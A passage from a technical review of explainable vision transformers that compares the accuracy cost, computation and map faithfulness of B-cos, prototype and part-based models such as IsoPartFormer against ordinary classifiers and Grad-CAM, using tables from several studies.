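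The shape of a part could also reveal the class, as it could in iFAM. Tomczyk and colleagues tested this by filling every part with the average colour while keeping its outline. The terms for single parts then identified 0.7% of the birds, barely above the 0.5% expected from guessing. Shape seems to matter very little for these parts on CUB.

The design doesn't explain what happens inside a part. An average CUB photograph has about 348 foreground patches, so each of the six parts holds roughly 58, and the patches within a part attend to one another freely. A difference of 2.4 for the head doesn't show whether the model used the crest, the beak or the compression artefacts that misled ProtoPNet. If every part contained such artefacts, the model could rely on them entirely and still have zero conflation. A B-cos encoder could at least trace the head's score to individual pixels.

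## How much accuracy do these designs give up?

IsoPartFormer, which encodes parts in isolation, scored 0.7 percentage points lower on CUB than the same model trained with full attention. Few published comparisons are this well controlled. To measure how much accuracy an explainable design gives up, researchers need to compare it with an ordinary classifier that has the same backbone, pretraining and training schedule, and give both models the same crop of each photograph at the same resolution. A difference in any of these can change accuracy by more than the design does.

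The choice of baseline can even change which model scores higher. Böhle and colleagues found that a B-cos version of ResNet-101, a convolutional network, scored 1.1 points below the ordinary version on ImageNet, but 6.2 points above an ordinary version trained without bias terms. They argue that the comparison without biases is fair, since B-cos networks have none. But someone choosing between the models can keep the biases in the ordinary one, so 1.1 points is the better estimate of the accuracy given up.

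### B-cos transformers trained from scratch

Böhle and colleagues trained ordinary and B-cos transformers in four sizes on ImageNet, all for 90 epochs (passes through the training images). They also trained a set with the four-layer convolutional stem that made the heatmaps more coherent.

| Model | Ordinary (%) | B-cos (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 70.3 | 60.0 | −10.3 |
| Small | 74.4 | 69.2 | −5.2 |
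| Base | 75.3 | 74.4 | −0.9 |
| Large | 75.8 | 75.1 | −0.7 |
| Tiny with stem | 72.6 | 67.3 | −5.3 |
| Small with stem | 75.7 | 74.5 | −1.2 |
| Base with stem | 76.8 | 77.1 | +0.3 |
| Large with stem | 77.9 | 77.8 | −0.1 |

The B-cos design lowers accuracy substantially in small transformers but only slightly in large ones. The stem raises accuracy in both kinds of network, but more in the B-cos versions. At Base size, it adds 1.5 points to the ordinary ViT and 2.7 to the B-cos ViT.

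Even the best B-cos transformer scored only 77.8% on ImageNet, compared with 84.20% for the ordinary ViT-Base that Ghiasi and colleagues tested in 2022. But its ordinary counterpart reached only 77.9%, so nearly all of this gap comes from how the networks were trained. The B-cos transformer and its counterpart were trained on ImageNet alone for 90 epochs, which is a short schedule, while many stronger models first learn from much larger collections of images.

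The near-zero loss of accuracy for large B-cos transformers was measured after short training on ImageNet, and it may not hold under better training. Böhle and colleagues tried a longer schedule of 600 epochs, with more varied training images, but only on convolutional networks. The B-cos ResNet-50 fell 1.4 points behind the ordinary one, up from 0.2 with the shorter schedule, and two sizes of ConvNeXt, a more recent network, lost 5.0 and 4.4 points. The researchers note that other teams had carefully tuned this schedule for the ordinary ConvNeXt, and they expect similar tuning to help the B-cos version. That is plausible, but the same would apply to any new design, and users have to choose between the models that exist.

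### Converting an ordinary network

Another way to benefit from better training is to start from a pretrained network. In *B-cosification*, Arya and colleagues convert ordinary networks into B-cos networks, beginning with changes that do not affect the output.

The first layer has to accept six colour channels instead of three. Ordinary networks normalise each channel by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, and the same operation turns "1 − red" into exactly the negative of normalised red. If the old weights for a unit are w_r, w_g and w_b, the new ones are

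$$w' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,w_r,\ w_g,\ w_b,\ -w_r,\ -w_g,\ -w_b\,]$$

For example, a normalised red value of 0.8 with a weight of 0.5 used to add 0.4. It now adds 0.25 × 0.8 + (−0.25) × (−0.8), which is also 0.4. Because the normalisation is kept, a pixel of exactly the average colour becomes six zeros and can't contribute to any logit.

The converted network also keeps its activation functions. ReLU is a special case of MaxOut in which one of the two weight vectors is zero. GELU, which most ViTs use, multiplies its input by a factor that depends on that input, so the factor becomes part of the matrix W(x), as the cosines do.

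The weights keep their original lengths too, although the B-cos unit was designed with weights of length 1. Arya and colleagues argue that this makes no difference where a normalisation layer follows, because normalisation cancels any rescaling. But some layers aren't followed by normalisation, and the original argument for alignment relied on unit-length weights limiting each output.

At this point the network is a B-cos network with B = 1 and bias terms, and it makes the same predictions as before. The researchers then set B to 2 and remove the biases, which changes the predictions, and fine-tune the network on ImageNet for up to 90 epochs. They also tested gentler transitions on ResNet-18, such as raising B gradually or learning it during training. These reached between 70.2% and 71.8% accuracy, compared with 71.5% for the abrupt change, so the researchers chose the abrupt change because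 it was simpler.

Converted transformers were often more accurate than B-cos transformers trained from scratch, particularly at small sizes. The converted Tiny ViT reached 69.3%, compared with 60.0% when trained from scratch, and the Small ViT reached 75.2%, compared with 69.2%. Both matched the models trained from scratch after 10 epochs of fine-tuning, a ninth of the original schedule. The Base and Large versions needed 57 and 66 epochs, and with a stem, those two sizes never matched the models trained from scratch. Each ViT run took one to two days on eight A100 processors.

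These savings leave out the 90 epochs that produced the ordinary network in the first place. That is reasonable if the network already exists, but it makes the accuracies harder to compare, since the converted networks had trained for 180 epochs in total. Arya and colleagues therefore gave the ordinary and B-cos networks another 90 epochs as well:

| Model | Converted (%) | Ordinary, 180 epochs (%) | B-cos from scratch, 180 epochs (%) |
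|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 69.3 | 72.1 | 63.7 |
| Small | 75.2 | 76.4 | 72.5 |
| Base | 75.3 | 75.8 | 75.3 |
| Large | 75.5 | 75.7 | 75.6 |
| Tiny with stem | 72.3 | 74.8 | 70.1 |
| Small with stem | 76.0 | 76.9 | 75.9 |
| Base with stem | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| Large with stem | 77.1 | 77.6 | 77.7 |

With equal training, the ordinary transformer was always more accurate than the converted one, by 0.2 to 2.8 points. For the larger models, conversion had no advantage over training a B-cos network from scratch for the same number of epochs.

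After 180 epochs, the converted Tiny model was still 5.6 points ahead of the one trained from scratch. Small B-cos transformers may therefore lose so much accuracy partly because they are hard to train, and not only because of limits on what such a small network can represent. The comparison isn't perfect, because the converted network kept its GELU functions and unnormalised weights. With normalised weights, though, the converted Tiny model still reached 68.5%.

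Normalising the weights raised accuracy in five of the six transformers that Arya and colleagues tested. The Base model with a stem reached 78.3%, 1.1 points more than its ordinary counterpart trained for 180 epochs. This is the best evidence that a B-cos transformer need not lose any accuracy. However, it comes from a side experiment that measured only accuracy, and they kept the unnormalised weights as their standard recipe.

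It is less clear whether conversion can preserve the benefits of a much stronger starting network. The researchers converted two ordinary versions of ResNet-50, one with 76.1% accuracy and one that had reached 80.9% through longer training and more varied images. After conversion they reached 76.5% and 77.3%, so the stronger network lost most of its lead. The fine-tuning recipe probably caused most of this drop, because the stronger network fell to 77.7% when the researchers fine-tuned it in the same way without converting it. A recipe closer to the original one might preserve more of the accuracy, and these results suggest that conversion itself lowers it by only about 0.4 points.

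They also converted CLIP, which can classify images by comparing them with written class names. They used a version with a ResNet-50 image encoder, not a ViT, and trained the converted encoder to reproduce the original's image vectors. Without training on the test tasks, the converted model averaged 47.2% accuracy on natural photographs, compared with 51.5% for the original.

The losses behind that average varied widely between tasks. The conversion used ImageNet photographs, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only one point, from 60% to 59%. Accuracy fell from 54% to 37% on car models and from 58% to 38% on handwritten digits. Conversion therefore preserved CLIP's abilities mainly on images like those used for fine-tuning, but people often choose CLIP because it works on many other kinds.

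### Prototype models and the bird in the box

The published results for prototype transformers suggest that explanations cost nothing and may even improve accuracy. Ma and colleagues compared ProtoViT and ProtoPFormer with the plain backbones on CUB, using three small ViTs with between 5 and 22 million parameters:

| Backbone | Plain classifier (%) | ProtoPFormer (%) | ProtoViT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
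| DeiT-Tiny | 80.57 | 82.26 | 82.92 |
| DeiT-Small | 84.28 | 84.85 | 85.37 |
| CaiT-XXS | 83.95 | 84.79 | 85.82 |

ProtoViT beat the plain classifier by 1.1 to 2.4 points on bird photographs and by 1.8 to 2.8 points on a dataset of car models. However, Ma and colleagues trained ProtoViT on photographs cropped around the bird and took the plain classifiers' results from the ProtoPFormer paper instead of training their own. A tighter crop gives the bird more pixels and removes distracting background, so it could account for some or all of the advantage on birds.

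Tomczyk and colleagues measured how much cropping the photographs affects ProtoViT's accuracy. The released version, which crops the birds using CUB's annotated bounding boxes, reached 86.6%, while a version trained on full photographs reached 82.5%. This 4.1-point difference is larger than any of ProtoViT's leads over the plain classifiers. On full photographs, ProtoViT is also 1.5 points below the published figure for its plain CaiT backbone, and on cars it reached 90.2%, the same as the plain backbone.

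Other models depend less on the crop. When the researchers trained several of them on crops from IsoPartFormer's automatic mask, ProtoPNet gained 1.1 points on CUB, ProtoPFormer 0.7, Zhu and colleagues' model 1.4 and a B-cos ViT 2.5. ProtoViT gained 5.4, perhaps because its prototypes cover only a few patches each and so benefit more from a larger bird.

The claim that prototypes improve accuracy isn't well supported, but the evidence doesn't show a large loss either. Class-specific attention more clearly reduces accuracy. Prompt-CAM scores 6.7 points lower than a linear classifier on the same frozen features, so differences in pretraining can't explain the gap.

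### Eleven datasets

Tomczyk and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, training and testing every model on the same images from eleven datasets. Seven datasets require distinguishing similar types of birds, aircraft, cars, flowers, pets or dogs, and four contain more general objects. The table shows results for four of the datasets and the average over all eleven. The earlier models keep their usual full attention, which can leak information between parts, while IsoPartFormer encodes each part in isolation.

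| Model | Backbone | CUB | Aircraft | Cars | Dogs | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | CaiT-XXS | 82.9 | 84.2 | 90.8 | 81.9 | 88.8 |
| ProtoPFormer | CaiT-XXS | 84.0 | 84.3 | 90.8 | 81.7 | 88.5 |
| ProtoViT | CaiT-XXS | 82.5 | 86.1 | 90.2 | 83.8 | 89.3 |
| PDiscoFormer | ViT-Base | 88.8 | 50.6 | 85.6 | 85.7 | 87.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues' model | ViT-Base | 89.2 | 91.0 | 94.2 | 88.1 | 93.7 |
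| Sum-of-Parts | ViT-Base | 80.5 | 60.4 | 14.6 | 80.4 | 77.2 |
| B-cos ViT | ViT-Base | 75.1 | 59.2 | 72.7 | 89.2 | 83.2 |
| IsoPartFormer | ViT-Base | 90.7 | 90.3 | 92.8 | 87.7 | 93.0 |
| IsoPartFormer | ViT-g | 91.9 | 91.5 | 93.3 | 90.4 | 94.3 |

These averages are a poor measure of how much accuracy each design gives up, because the models start from different backbones and training recipes. The B-cos ViT, for example, has the lowest score on CUB, but on Dogs it beats every earlier part-based model in the table, and on PartImageNet, one of the general datasets, it ties with the larger IsoPartFormer at 90.7%. Dogs and PartImageNet both take their photographs from ImageNet, the collection on which B-cos networks usually train, and the model's training data may even include some of the test images. Its weak results on aircraft and cars probably reflect this narrow pretraining more than the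 B-cos design. Several of its competitors start from DINOv2, which was trained on a far larger and more varied collection.

Some of the other low scores are due far more to poor training recipes than to the explanation requirement. PDiscoFormer's frozen backbone seems to be why it did so badly on aircraft, since retraining improved its score greatly even under isolation. Sum-of-Parts rose from 14.6% to 64.2% on cars after similar retraining.

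IsoPartFormer has the highest average only with ViT-g, a version of DINOv2 with more than a billion parameters. At Base size, Zhu and colleagues' model averages 0.7 points higher. IsoPartFormer is ahead on CUB, but it crops its photographs and uses images of 448 × 448 pixels, while Zhu and colleagues' model uses 224 × 224. With the same crop, their model reached 90.6%, compared with IsoPartFormer's 90.7%.

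IsoPartFormer's largest deficit is on objects from PASCAL VOC, where the ViT-g version reached 93.6% and Zhu and colleagues' model 96.8%. Tomczyk and colleagues suggest that models that can use the background have an advantage on general objects, since water makes a ship more likely than an aircraft. IsoPartFormer with full attention, which can also use the background left in the crop, reached 95.8%, which fits this explanation. If it is correct, some of the accuracy was given up deliberately. A classifier that can't use the sea to recognise a ship will make more mistakes on ordinary photographs of ships, but its explanation won't present evidence from the sea as evidence from the ship.

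### The same backbone and the same crop

Tomczyk and colleagues trained the leading models with a ViT-g backbone on three of the datasets to separate the effect of the design from that of the backbone. They also fine-tuned ViT-g as a plain classifier on IsoPartFormer's crops.

| Model on ViT-g | CUB (%) | Aircraft (%) | Cars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 92.1 | 93.3 | 95.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues' model | 89.5 | 94.1 | 95.2 |
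| PDiscoFormer | 89.2 | 63.4 | 92.8 |
| Sum-of-Parts | 91.3 | 74.9 | 66.4 |
| IsoPartFormer with full attention | 92.6 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| IsoPartFormer | 91.9 | 91.5 | 93.3 |

IsoPartFormer is 0.2 points less accurate than the plain classifier on CUB and 1.8 points less accurate on both the aircraft and car datasets. Its CUB accuracy varied by about 0.3 points over three training runs, so the 0.2-point difference could be chance. The 1.8-point differences are much larger than that variation.

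Compared with its own full-attention version, IsoPartFormer loses 0.7 points on CUB, 3.1 on aircraft and 1.7 on cars. The full-attention version beats the plain classifier on CUB and aircraft, so dividing the image into parts and comparing them with prototypes seems to help. Isolating the parts then loses more than this gain, which leaves IsoPartFormer below the plain classifier on all three datasets. The relevant loss is 0.2 to 1.8 points for someone deciding whether to replace a plain classifier, and 0.7 to 3.1 points for someone who already wants a part-based model and is deciding whether to isolate its parts.

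The researchers chose IsoPartFormer's training settings by testing a dozen combinations on held-out images from these same three datasets, while the plain classifier was just the first stage of their Sum-of-Parts training. A similar search might have raised the plain classifier's accuracy and widened the gap slightly. Still, this comparison controls for more than any of the others, and the loss of accuracy is small.

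Zhu and colleagues' model beats the plain classifier on aircraft and cars, but with the leakage that IsoPartFormer's users are paying to avoid.

### Computation and annotation

Explanations can also cost computing time. Tomczyk and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations each model needs for one CUB photograph, in billions:

| Model | With ViT-Base | With ViT-g |
|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 215 | 2,593 |
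| Zhu and colleagues' model | 51 | 624 |
| PDiscoFormer | 304 | 3,578 |
| Sum-of-Parts | 4,513 | 54,459 |
| IsoPartFormer | 7,052 | 9,095 |

Zhu and colleagues' model needs less computation than the plain classifier, mainly because it uses smaller images. Sum-of-Parts needs a lot of computation because it runs the network separately on each of 20 overlapping groups of patches.

With ViT-g, IsoPartFormer needs 3.5 times as much computation as the plain classifier. Little of the extra computation comes from isolating the parts, because six small parts take less work to process than one full image in which every patch attends to every other. IsoPartFormer's classifier needs only 2,456 billion operations, even though it processes both the photograph and its mirror image. Finding the bird and dividing it into parts takes the other 6,639 billion.

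That step is the same for the Base version, which therefore needs about 33 times as much computation as a plain ViT-Base. The Base version also uses ViT-g to find the parts, so calling it a Base-size model is somewhat misleading. Running the plain ViT-g classifier instead would take about a third of the computation and give higher accuracy on all three datasets.

More detailed explanations also take more computation. IsoPartFormer compares every pair of parts, so going from 6 to 12 parts raises the number of pairs from 15 to 66. On a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, a training step on 16 images goes from one second to about three, which is still practical.

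Apart from any loss of accuracy, some of these designs require people to draw every box or label every part by hand. ConceptTransformer's gains on CUB depended on annotated part locations, and the released ProtoViT depends on annotated boxes. IsoPartFormer needs neither, except on PASCAL VOC, where boxes define which object every model has to classify. Its accuracy on CUB was 91.9% whether it used its own crops or the annotators' boxes.

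ProtoViT was nearly as accurate with the automatic crops (87.1%) as with the annotated boxes (87.5%). Automatic cropping avoids the manual work, but finding the foreground takes 1,454 billion operations per photograph, almost seven times as many as classifying it with a plain ViT-Base.

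## Do built-in maps beat Grad-CAM?

Grad-CAM can be run on any trained vision transformer without retraining, and each map takes only one forward and one backward pass. Built-in designs require training time and computation and sometimes reduce accuracy, so their maps should be clearly better than Grad-CAM's to justify using them. The built-in maps of B-cos transformers are clearly better on the two measures researchers use most. The evidence for part-based models is much weaker, and in one test on bird photographs Grad-CAM did better than nearly all of them.

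The answer depends heavily on whether a study applies both maps to the same model. If a B-cos map scores 80% and Grad-CAM scores 40% on the same B-cos transformer, the B-cos map explains that transformer better, by that measure. But someone who decides against B-cos networks would run Grad-CAM on an ordinary ViT, so many studies compare a built-in map on one model with Grad-CAM on another. This is closer to the choice users face, but the two models may react differently to the damaged or composite images used for testing, and the scores could reflect that difference as well as the quality of the maps. The comparison in which Prompt-CAM beat Grad-CAM had this problem, because the Grad-CAM maps explained a separate linear classifier.

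### The grid pointing game

The grid pointing game creates images in which the experimenter knows where the evidence for each class should be:

1. Pick photographs of different classes that the model classifies correctly and with high confidence.
2. Tile four of them into a 2 × 2 grid, or nine into a 3 × 3 grid.
3. Compute a heatmap for each class in the grid.
4. Set the negative values to zero and measure how much of the rest falls on the right tile.
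5. Average the result over all classes and grids.

If A⁺(p) is the positive part of the heatmap at pixel p, the score for class i is

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{tile } i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{grid}} A^+(p)}$$

Suppose a grid shows a swan, a forklift, a clock and a lion. If the swan heatmap's positive values add up to 6 on the swan's tile, 2 on the lion's and 1 on each of the others, its score is 60%. A heatmap with the same value everywhere scores 25% on a 2 × 2 grid and 11% on a 3 × 3 grid.

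A method that produces the same map for every class, such as attention rollout, also averages exactly 25% on a 2 × 2 grid. If it puts 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of its map on the four tiles, those are its scores for the four classes, and any other split would also average 25%. The game is therefore a good test of whether a map distinguishes between classes.

The game can't show whether a map is right about the details. A swan heatmap that highlights only the water around the swan scores 100%, whether or not the model used the water. The game also assumes that the model takes its evidence for each class from that class's tile. In a transformer, attention can carry information between tiles, and part of the lion may slightly resemble a swan. A map that correctly shows such evidence loses points. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge in their journal paper that small contributions from other tiles may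 be faithful to the model even though the score penalises them.

Ignoring negative values also affects the score. If neighbouring pixels on the lion's tile contribute +3 and −3 to the swan's logit, they cancel in the sum, but the +3 still counts as misplaced evidence. The journal paper therefore smooths its ImageNet maps over 15 × 15 pixel areas before scoring them, except for Grad-CAM's maps, which are already coarse. A pixel-level map's score can thus depend partly on how much it is smoothed.

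### The deletion test

A deletion test removes pixels from a photograph step by step, starting with those a map ranks as most important, and records the model's confidence in the correct class after each step. If the decision depends on the pixels the map ranks highest, confidence should fall quickly.

Researchers can also remove the least important pixels first, in which case confidence should stay high. The area between the two confidence curves combines both results. For example, if confidence averages 48% of its original value when the most important pixels go first and 96% when the least important go first, the area is 0.48. A map that ranks pixels at random should score about zero.

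This test measures how much the prediction depends on the removed pixels, which an exact sum of contributions doesn't guarantee, and it doesn't assume that the model uses the object. But a photograph full of holes is unlike anything in the training data. Confidence may fall because the model relied on the missing pixels or because the holes themselves disrupted it, and holes disrupt some models more than others.

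The experimenter also has to choose what replaces the removed pixels. In *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers*, Böhle and colleagues set each removed pixel's whole encoding to zero. A B-cos network encodes a pixel as six values, which add up to 3 for any real colour, so six zeros don't correspond to a real colour. Zeroing the encoding also makes the pixel's contribution exactly zero. The contribution map describes this change, apart from its effect on the matrix W(x), so this choice may favour B-cos maps somewhat.

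### B-cos transformers against an adapted Grad-CAM

Böhle and colleagues ran both tests on nine B-cos transformers of the holistic design, which take their tokens from a frozen convolutional network. They compared the built-in contribution maps with several post hoc methods applied to the same models, including Grad-CAM adapted to transformers, integrated gradients, attention rollout and the attention weights of the last layer. They left out relevance propagation methods, which pass a score backwards through the network by special rules, because nobody had defined such rules for B-cos transformers.

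For the grid pointing game, they used 250 grids of four photographs. They shrank each grid from 448 × 448 to 224 × 224 pixels because a ViT with learned positions accepts only one image size. Each photograph was therefore 112 × 112 pixels. For the deletion test, they used the 250 photographs that each model classified correctly with the most confidence, and removed up to a quarter of the pixels.

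The built-in maps scored best on both tests for every model. Attention rollout was the best post hoc method on both tests. On average, the built-in maps scored 2.47 times as high as rollout on localisation and 1.99 times as high on deletion.

Rollout's localisation score must average 25% on these grids, so the built-in maps averaged about 62%. Grad-CAM did no better than rollout, so it averaged 25% or less and was no better at finding the right photograph than a uniform grey map.

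The deletion result is the more impressive of the two, although its ratio is smaller. Most of those photographs show one main object, so it matters little that rollout does not use the class, yet the built-in maps still did twice as well. The result is also the best evidence that B-cos contributions, which are computed with the attention weights held fixed, are a useful guide to what a trained transformer depends on.

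One likely reason for Grad-CAM's failure is that it stops at the tokens, so it credits the lion's tile with any evidence that attention has moved there from the swan. The contribution map traces that evidence back to the swan's pixels. Grad-CAM did much better on convolutional B-cos networks, which fits this explanation, since their features stay closer to the image regions they represent. But the failure could also be due to how the study adapted Grad-CAM to transformers, since it tested only one of several ways to do so.

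The researchers also ran post hoc methods on ordinary hybrids built the same way. Integrated gradients localised best among these methods, but the built-in maps on B-cos models scored 2.32 times as high. Integrated gradients therefore scored about 27%, barely above chance, and Grad-CAM scored no higher. The B-cos maps also had a much larger area between the deletion curves than any post hoc method on the ordinary models. Böhle and colleagues warn that the larger area could reflect a difference in how stable the models are, so it isn't clear evidence that the maps are better.

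### Transformers without a convolutional backbone

In the journal paper, Böhle and colleagues repeated the localisation test on B-cos ViTs that learn directly from image patches or use only a short convolutional stem. This time, they ran the ViT on overlapping windows of 224 × 224 pixels, moving the window by 112 pixels at a time, instead of shrinking the grids. They argued that attention makes a composite image a much more unusual input for a transformer than for a convolutional network, because every layer processes all the photographs at once.

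This gives nine windows on a grid of four photographs. The four corner windows each contain a single photograph, so no information from the others can reach them. The procedure makes the images more natural for the model but also makes the task easier, because evidence has much less opportunity to move between photographs.

The table gives the average localisation scores in per cent. Chance is 25%, which is also what rollout scored.

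| Model | Built-in map | Integrated gradients, same B-cos model | Integrated gradients, ordinary ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 69.8 | 57.6 | 39.8 |
| Small | 72.1 | 57.1 | 41.2 |
| Base | 74.6 | 55.2 | 42.1 |
| Large | 74.0 | 56.3 | 41.8 |
| Tiny with stem | 86.8 | 56.5 | 40.4 |
| Small with stem | 87.4 | 57.0 | 41.5 |
| Base with stem | 86.5 | 57.9 | 42.0 |
| Large with stem | 87.3 | 57.4 | 42.0 |

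At Base size, the B-cos model's built-in map scores 32.5 points higher than integrated gradients does on an ordinary ViT. Of those points, 13.1 come from switching to the B-cos model while keeping integrated gradients, because that network is easier to explain by any method. The other 19.4 come from replacing integrated gradients with the built-in map.

The stem raises the built-in map's score by 12 to 17 points but barely changes the scores of integrated gradients. Accuracy has surprisingly little effect on localisation. The Tiny B-cos ViT loses far more accuracy than the larger models, but its maps localise nearly as well.

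Grad-CAM doesn't appear in this comparison, but Böhle and colleagues did test it elsewhere in the paper on two convolutional B-cos networks, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201, using 3 × 3 grids. The built-in maps scored 91.3% and 93.0% and beat every post hoc method, though the researchers describe Grad-CAM's performance as strong. They object that Grad-CAM explains only part of the network and gives a much coarser map. That is fair, but a user who only wants to know which object the network responded to may not need a finer map.

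### When an averaged map beats the exact one

DAVE, Wróbel and colleagues' method, applies the idea behind B-cos maps to transformers that were not designed to be explainable. It keeps the matrix each layer applied and drops the second gradient term described earlier, which measures how that matrix changes with the input. To do this, it runs the network normally but treats the attention weights, normalisation factors and similar quantities as constants during the backward pass. This gives a matrix W(x) for the whole network.

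In an ordinary ViT, this matrix tends to be noisy and to show a grid that follows the patches. DAVE reduces both by averaging over 50 altered copies of the image. Each copy gets a small random shift, a rotation of up to 20 degrees, sometimes a mirror reversal, and some noise. DAVE computes the matrix for each copy, reverses the shift, rotation or reflection so that the results line up, and averages them:

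$$\tilde W(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau,\varepsilon}\left[\tau^{-1}\bigl(W(\tau(x+\varepsilon))\bigr)\right]$$

Here τ is the movement and ε the noise. The final map multiplies this average by the original image, entry by entry. If a bird's beak matters, it should still matter when the photograph is slightly tilted, and the evidence should move with the beak. A grid caused by the patches stays put when the bird moves, so reversing the movement puts the grid in a different place in each copy, and averaging the copies blurs it away.

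Wróbel and colleagues compared DAVE with other post hoc methods on four ordinary Base-size transformers. AttnLRP and Transformer Attribution both build on relevance propagation. The scores are for 2 × 2 grids, in per cent:

| Method | ViT | DeiT | DeiT III | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 39.9 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 37.0 |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 | 54.6 | 53.8 | 37.5 |
| Transformer Attribution | 55.0 | 55.5 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
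| DAVE | 60.2 | 63.5 | 65.8 | 51.3 |

These results cast some doubt on the near-chance scores from the 2023 study. That study also tested Transformer Attribution on the ordinary hybrids, where the best method, integrated gradients, scored roughly 27%. Here Transformer Attribution scores 50% or more. The difference could come from the hybrid models, the shrunken photographs or the way the test was run. Grad-CAM, another post hoc method, could also do better in a different set-up, but Wróbel and colleagues didn't include it.

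They also applied DAVE to two B-cos transformers:

| Method | B-cos ViT | B-cos ViT with stem |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 55.7 | 55.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 58.0 | 57.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 60.3 | 61.3 |
| Built-in map | 79.7 | 87.7 |
| DAVE | 84.0 | 88.4 |

SmoothGrad averages ordinary gradients over noisy copies of the image. Without the stem, the built-in map is 19 to 24 points ahead of the three older methods but 4.3 points behind DAVE. With the stem, it is 26 to 32 points ahead of the older methods and 0.8 points behind DAVE.

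DAVE scores higher than the built-in map on the grid pointing game, which is odd if the game measures faithfulness. The built-in map is the exact split of the logit for the image being explained, apart from the position vectors' share, and DAVE replaces that map with an average over other images.

Suppose an image has one pixel on a beak and one on grass, both with a value of 1. The beak's weight is 2 in the original and in all the altered copies. The grass's weight is 3 in the original, but it varies across the copies and averages zero. The exact map assigns 2 to the beak and 3 to the grass, which add up to the logit of 5. The averaged map assigns 2 to the beak and 0 to the grass, so its contributions no longer add up to the logit. It shows all the evidence on the bird, even though more than half of the logit came from the grass.

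The exact map shows, by definition, how the network computed this logit, so averaging can only add error to that explanation. Someone who wants to know what the network generally relies on in photographs like this one may still prefer the averaged map, because the grass contribution, though real, disappears with the slightest tilt.

Another, less interesting explanation is that tidy maps score better in the game. In the journal paper, Böhle and colleagues kept only the 2.5% or so of pixels that contributed most to the maps of two convolutional B-cos networks. Localisation improved, even though this added no information and discarded part of the exact sum. DAVE's averaging may help for a similar reason, by removing small scattered values from the wrong tiles. The gain is largest for the ViT without a stem, whose built-in maps are the sparsest and noisiest, which fits either explanation. Blurring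 the exact map by a similar amount and scoring it again would help to distinguish the two.

The energy pointing game, a second measure in the same study, ranks the methods differently. It uses ordinary photographs and measures the share of positive evidence inside a box that annotators drew around the object. The built-in maps scored 69.4% without the stem and 75.6% with it, and DAVE raised these scores to 78.6% and 79.6%. Transformer Attribution scored between 79.6% and 81.9% on the four ordinary transformers, so on this measure a post hoc map on an ordinary ViT matches or beats the exact map on a B-cos ViT. This is weak evidence about faithfulness, because the comparison is across models and a faithful map will score badly if its model uses the background. But it shows that the large lead on composite grids doesn't carry over to every kind of localisation.

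Wróbel and colleagues also ran a deletion test, but only the version that removes the least important pixels first. On an ordinary ViT and on DeiT III, confidence stayed highest with DAVE's ranking. This shows that the model can do without the pixels DAVE ranks lowest. It is weaker evidence about the highest-ranked pixels, because a map that ranks all the background below the bird could do well even if it ordered the bird's pixels at random.

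### Grad-CAM on bird photographs

The part-based models are harder to compare with Grad-CAM because their explanations assign scores to parts, not pixels. Tomczyk and colleagues converted these scores into pixel maps and ran deletion and insertion tests on 200 CUB photographs. For IsoPartFormer, they spread each part's score evenly over its pixels. An insertion test starts with an empty image and adds the most important pixels first. A good map should make the model's confidence rise quickly, which gives a high score.

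The first two columns give the average confidence during each test, as a percentage of the confidence for the full photograph. The last column is the difference between them.

| Explanation | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-of-Parts | 16.1 | 93.8 | 77.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 9.1 | 80.3 | 71.2 |
| PDiscoFormer | 16.6 | 86.2 | 69.6 |
| IsoPartFormer | 17.2 | 86.2 | 69.0 |
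| ProtoPFormer | 30.5 | 88.4 | 57.9 |
| Zhu and colleagues' model | 30.8 | 78.6 | 47.8 |
| ProtoViT | 48.1 | 82.3 | 34.2 |
| B-cos ViT | 14.7 | 36.9 | 22.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 53.0 | 53.7 | 0.7 |

Grad-CAM has the best deletion score. Tomczyk and colleagues point out that it has an advantage in this test because it can single out a few very influential pixels, while their own explanation assigns a single value to a whole wing. That ability is also a reason to prefer Grad-CAM if the user wants to find those pixels.

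Each built-in explanation in this table comes from a different classifier, so the scores partly measure how well each classifier handles missing pixels. The B-cos ViT is the clearest example, with the second-best deletion score but by far the worst insertion score. A fragile model would produce this pattern with almost any map, because its confidence collapses once some pixels are removed and recovers only when nearly all of them are restored. ProtoViT has the opposite pattern, with high confidence in both tests, which suggests that missing pixels have little effect on it.

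The last column removes some of this effect. Adding pixels in random order is the reverse of removing them in random order, so if both tests fill the empty pixels in the same way, a random order should give the same average confidence in each. The expected difference between the tests is then zero, whether the model is fragile or robust. By this measure, Grad-CAM comes second, slightly ahead of PDiscoFormer and IsoPartFormer and far ahead of the B-cos ViT. ProtoPNet's pixel map does no better than chance.

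The B-cos result and the 2023 study can both be correct, although they seem to conflict. The 2023 study found that a B-cos map ranks pixels better than Grad-CAM does on the same B-cos transformer. This table doesn't include Grad-CAM on the B-cos ViT, where it might have done even worse than the B-cos map. The resolution of the maps could matter too. A B-cos map may rank scattered pixels highest, so the early stages of an insertion test would reveal isolated dots, while a coarse Grad-CAM map would reveal a connected piece of the bird. A network may recognise the connected piece much more easily, even if the dots include the pixels that contributed most to the original logit.

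Sum-of-Parts has the largest difference, although its 20 groups cover nearly the same area and the contributions it reports barely predict the effect of removing a group. A pixel test can't detect this failure, because a method can score well just by finding the right fifth of the image. A user who sees only the resulting map would learn that the bird mattered, but not which part of it.

Comparing each explanation with a random order on the same model is a fairer test of the parts. Tomczyk and colleagues removed whole parts in order of claimed importance. For IsoPartFormer, this lowered average confidence by 15.7 percentage points more than removing parts in a random order. The difference was 12.0 points for PDiscoFormer, 10.7 for ProtoPNet, 9.0 for Zhu and colleagues' model, about 3 for both ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT, and 0.4 for Sum-of-Parts.

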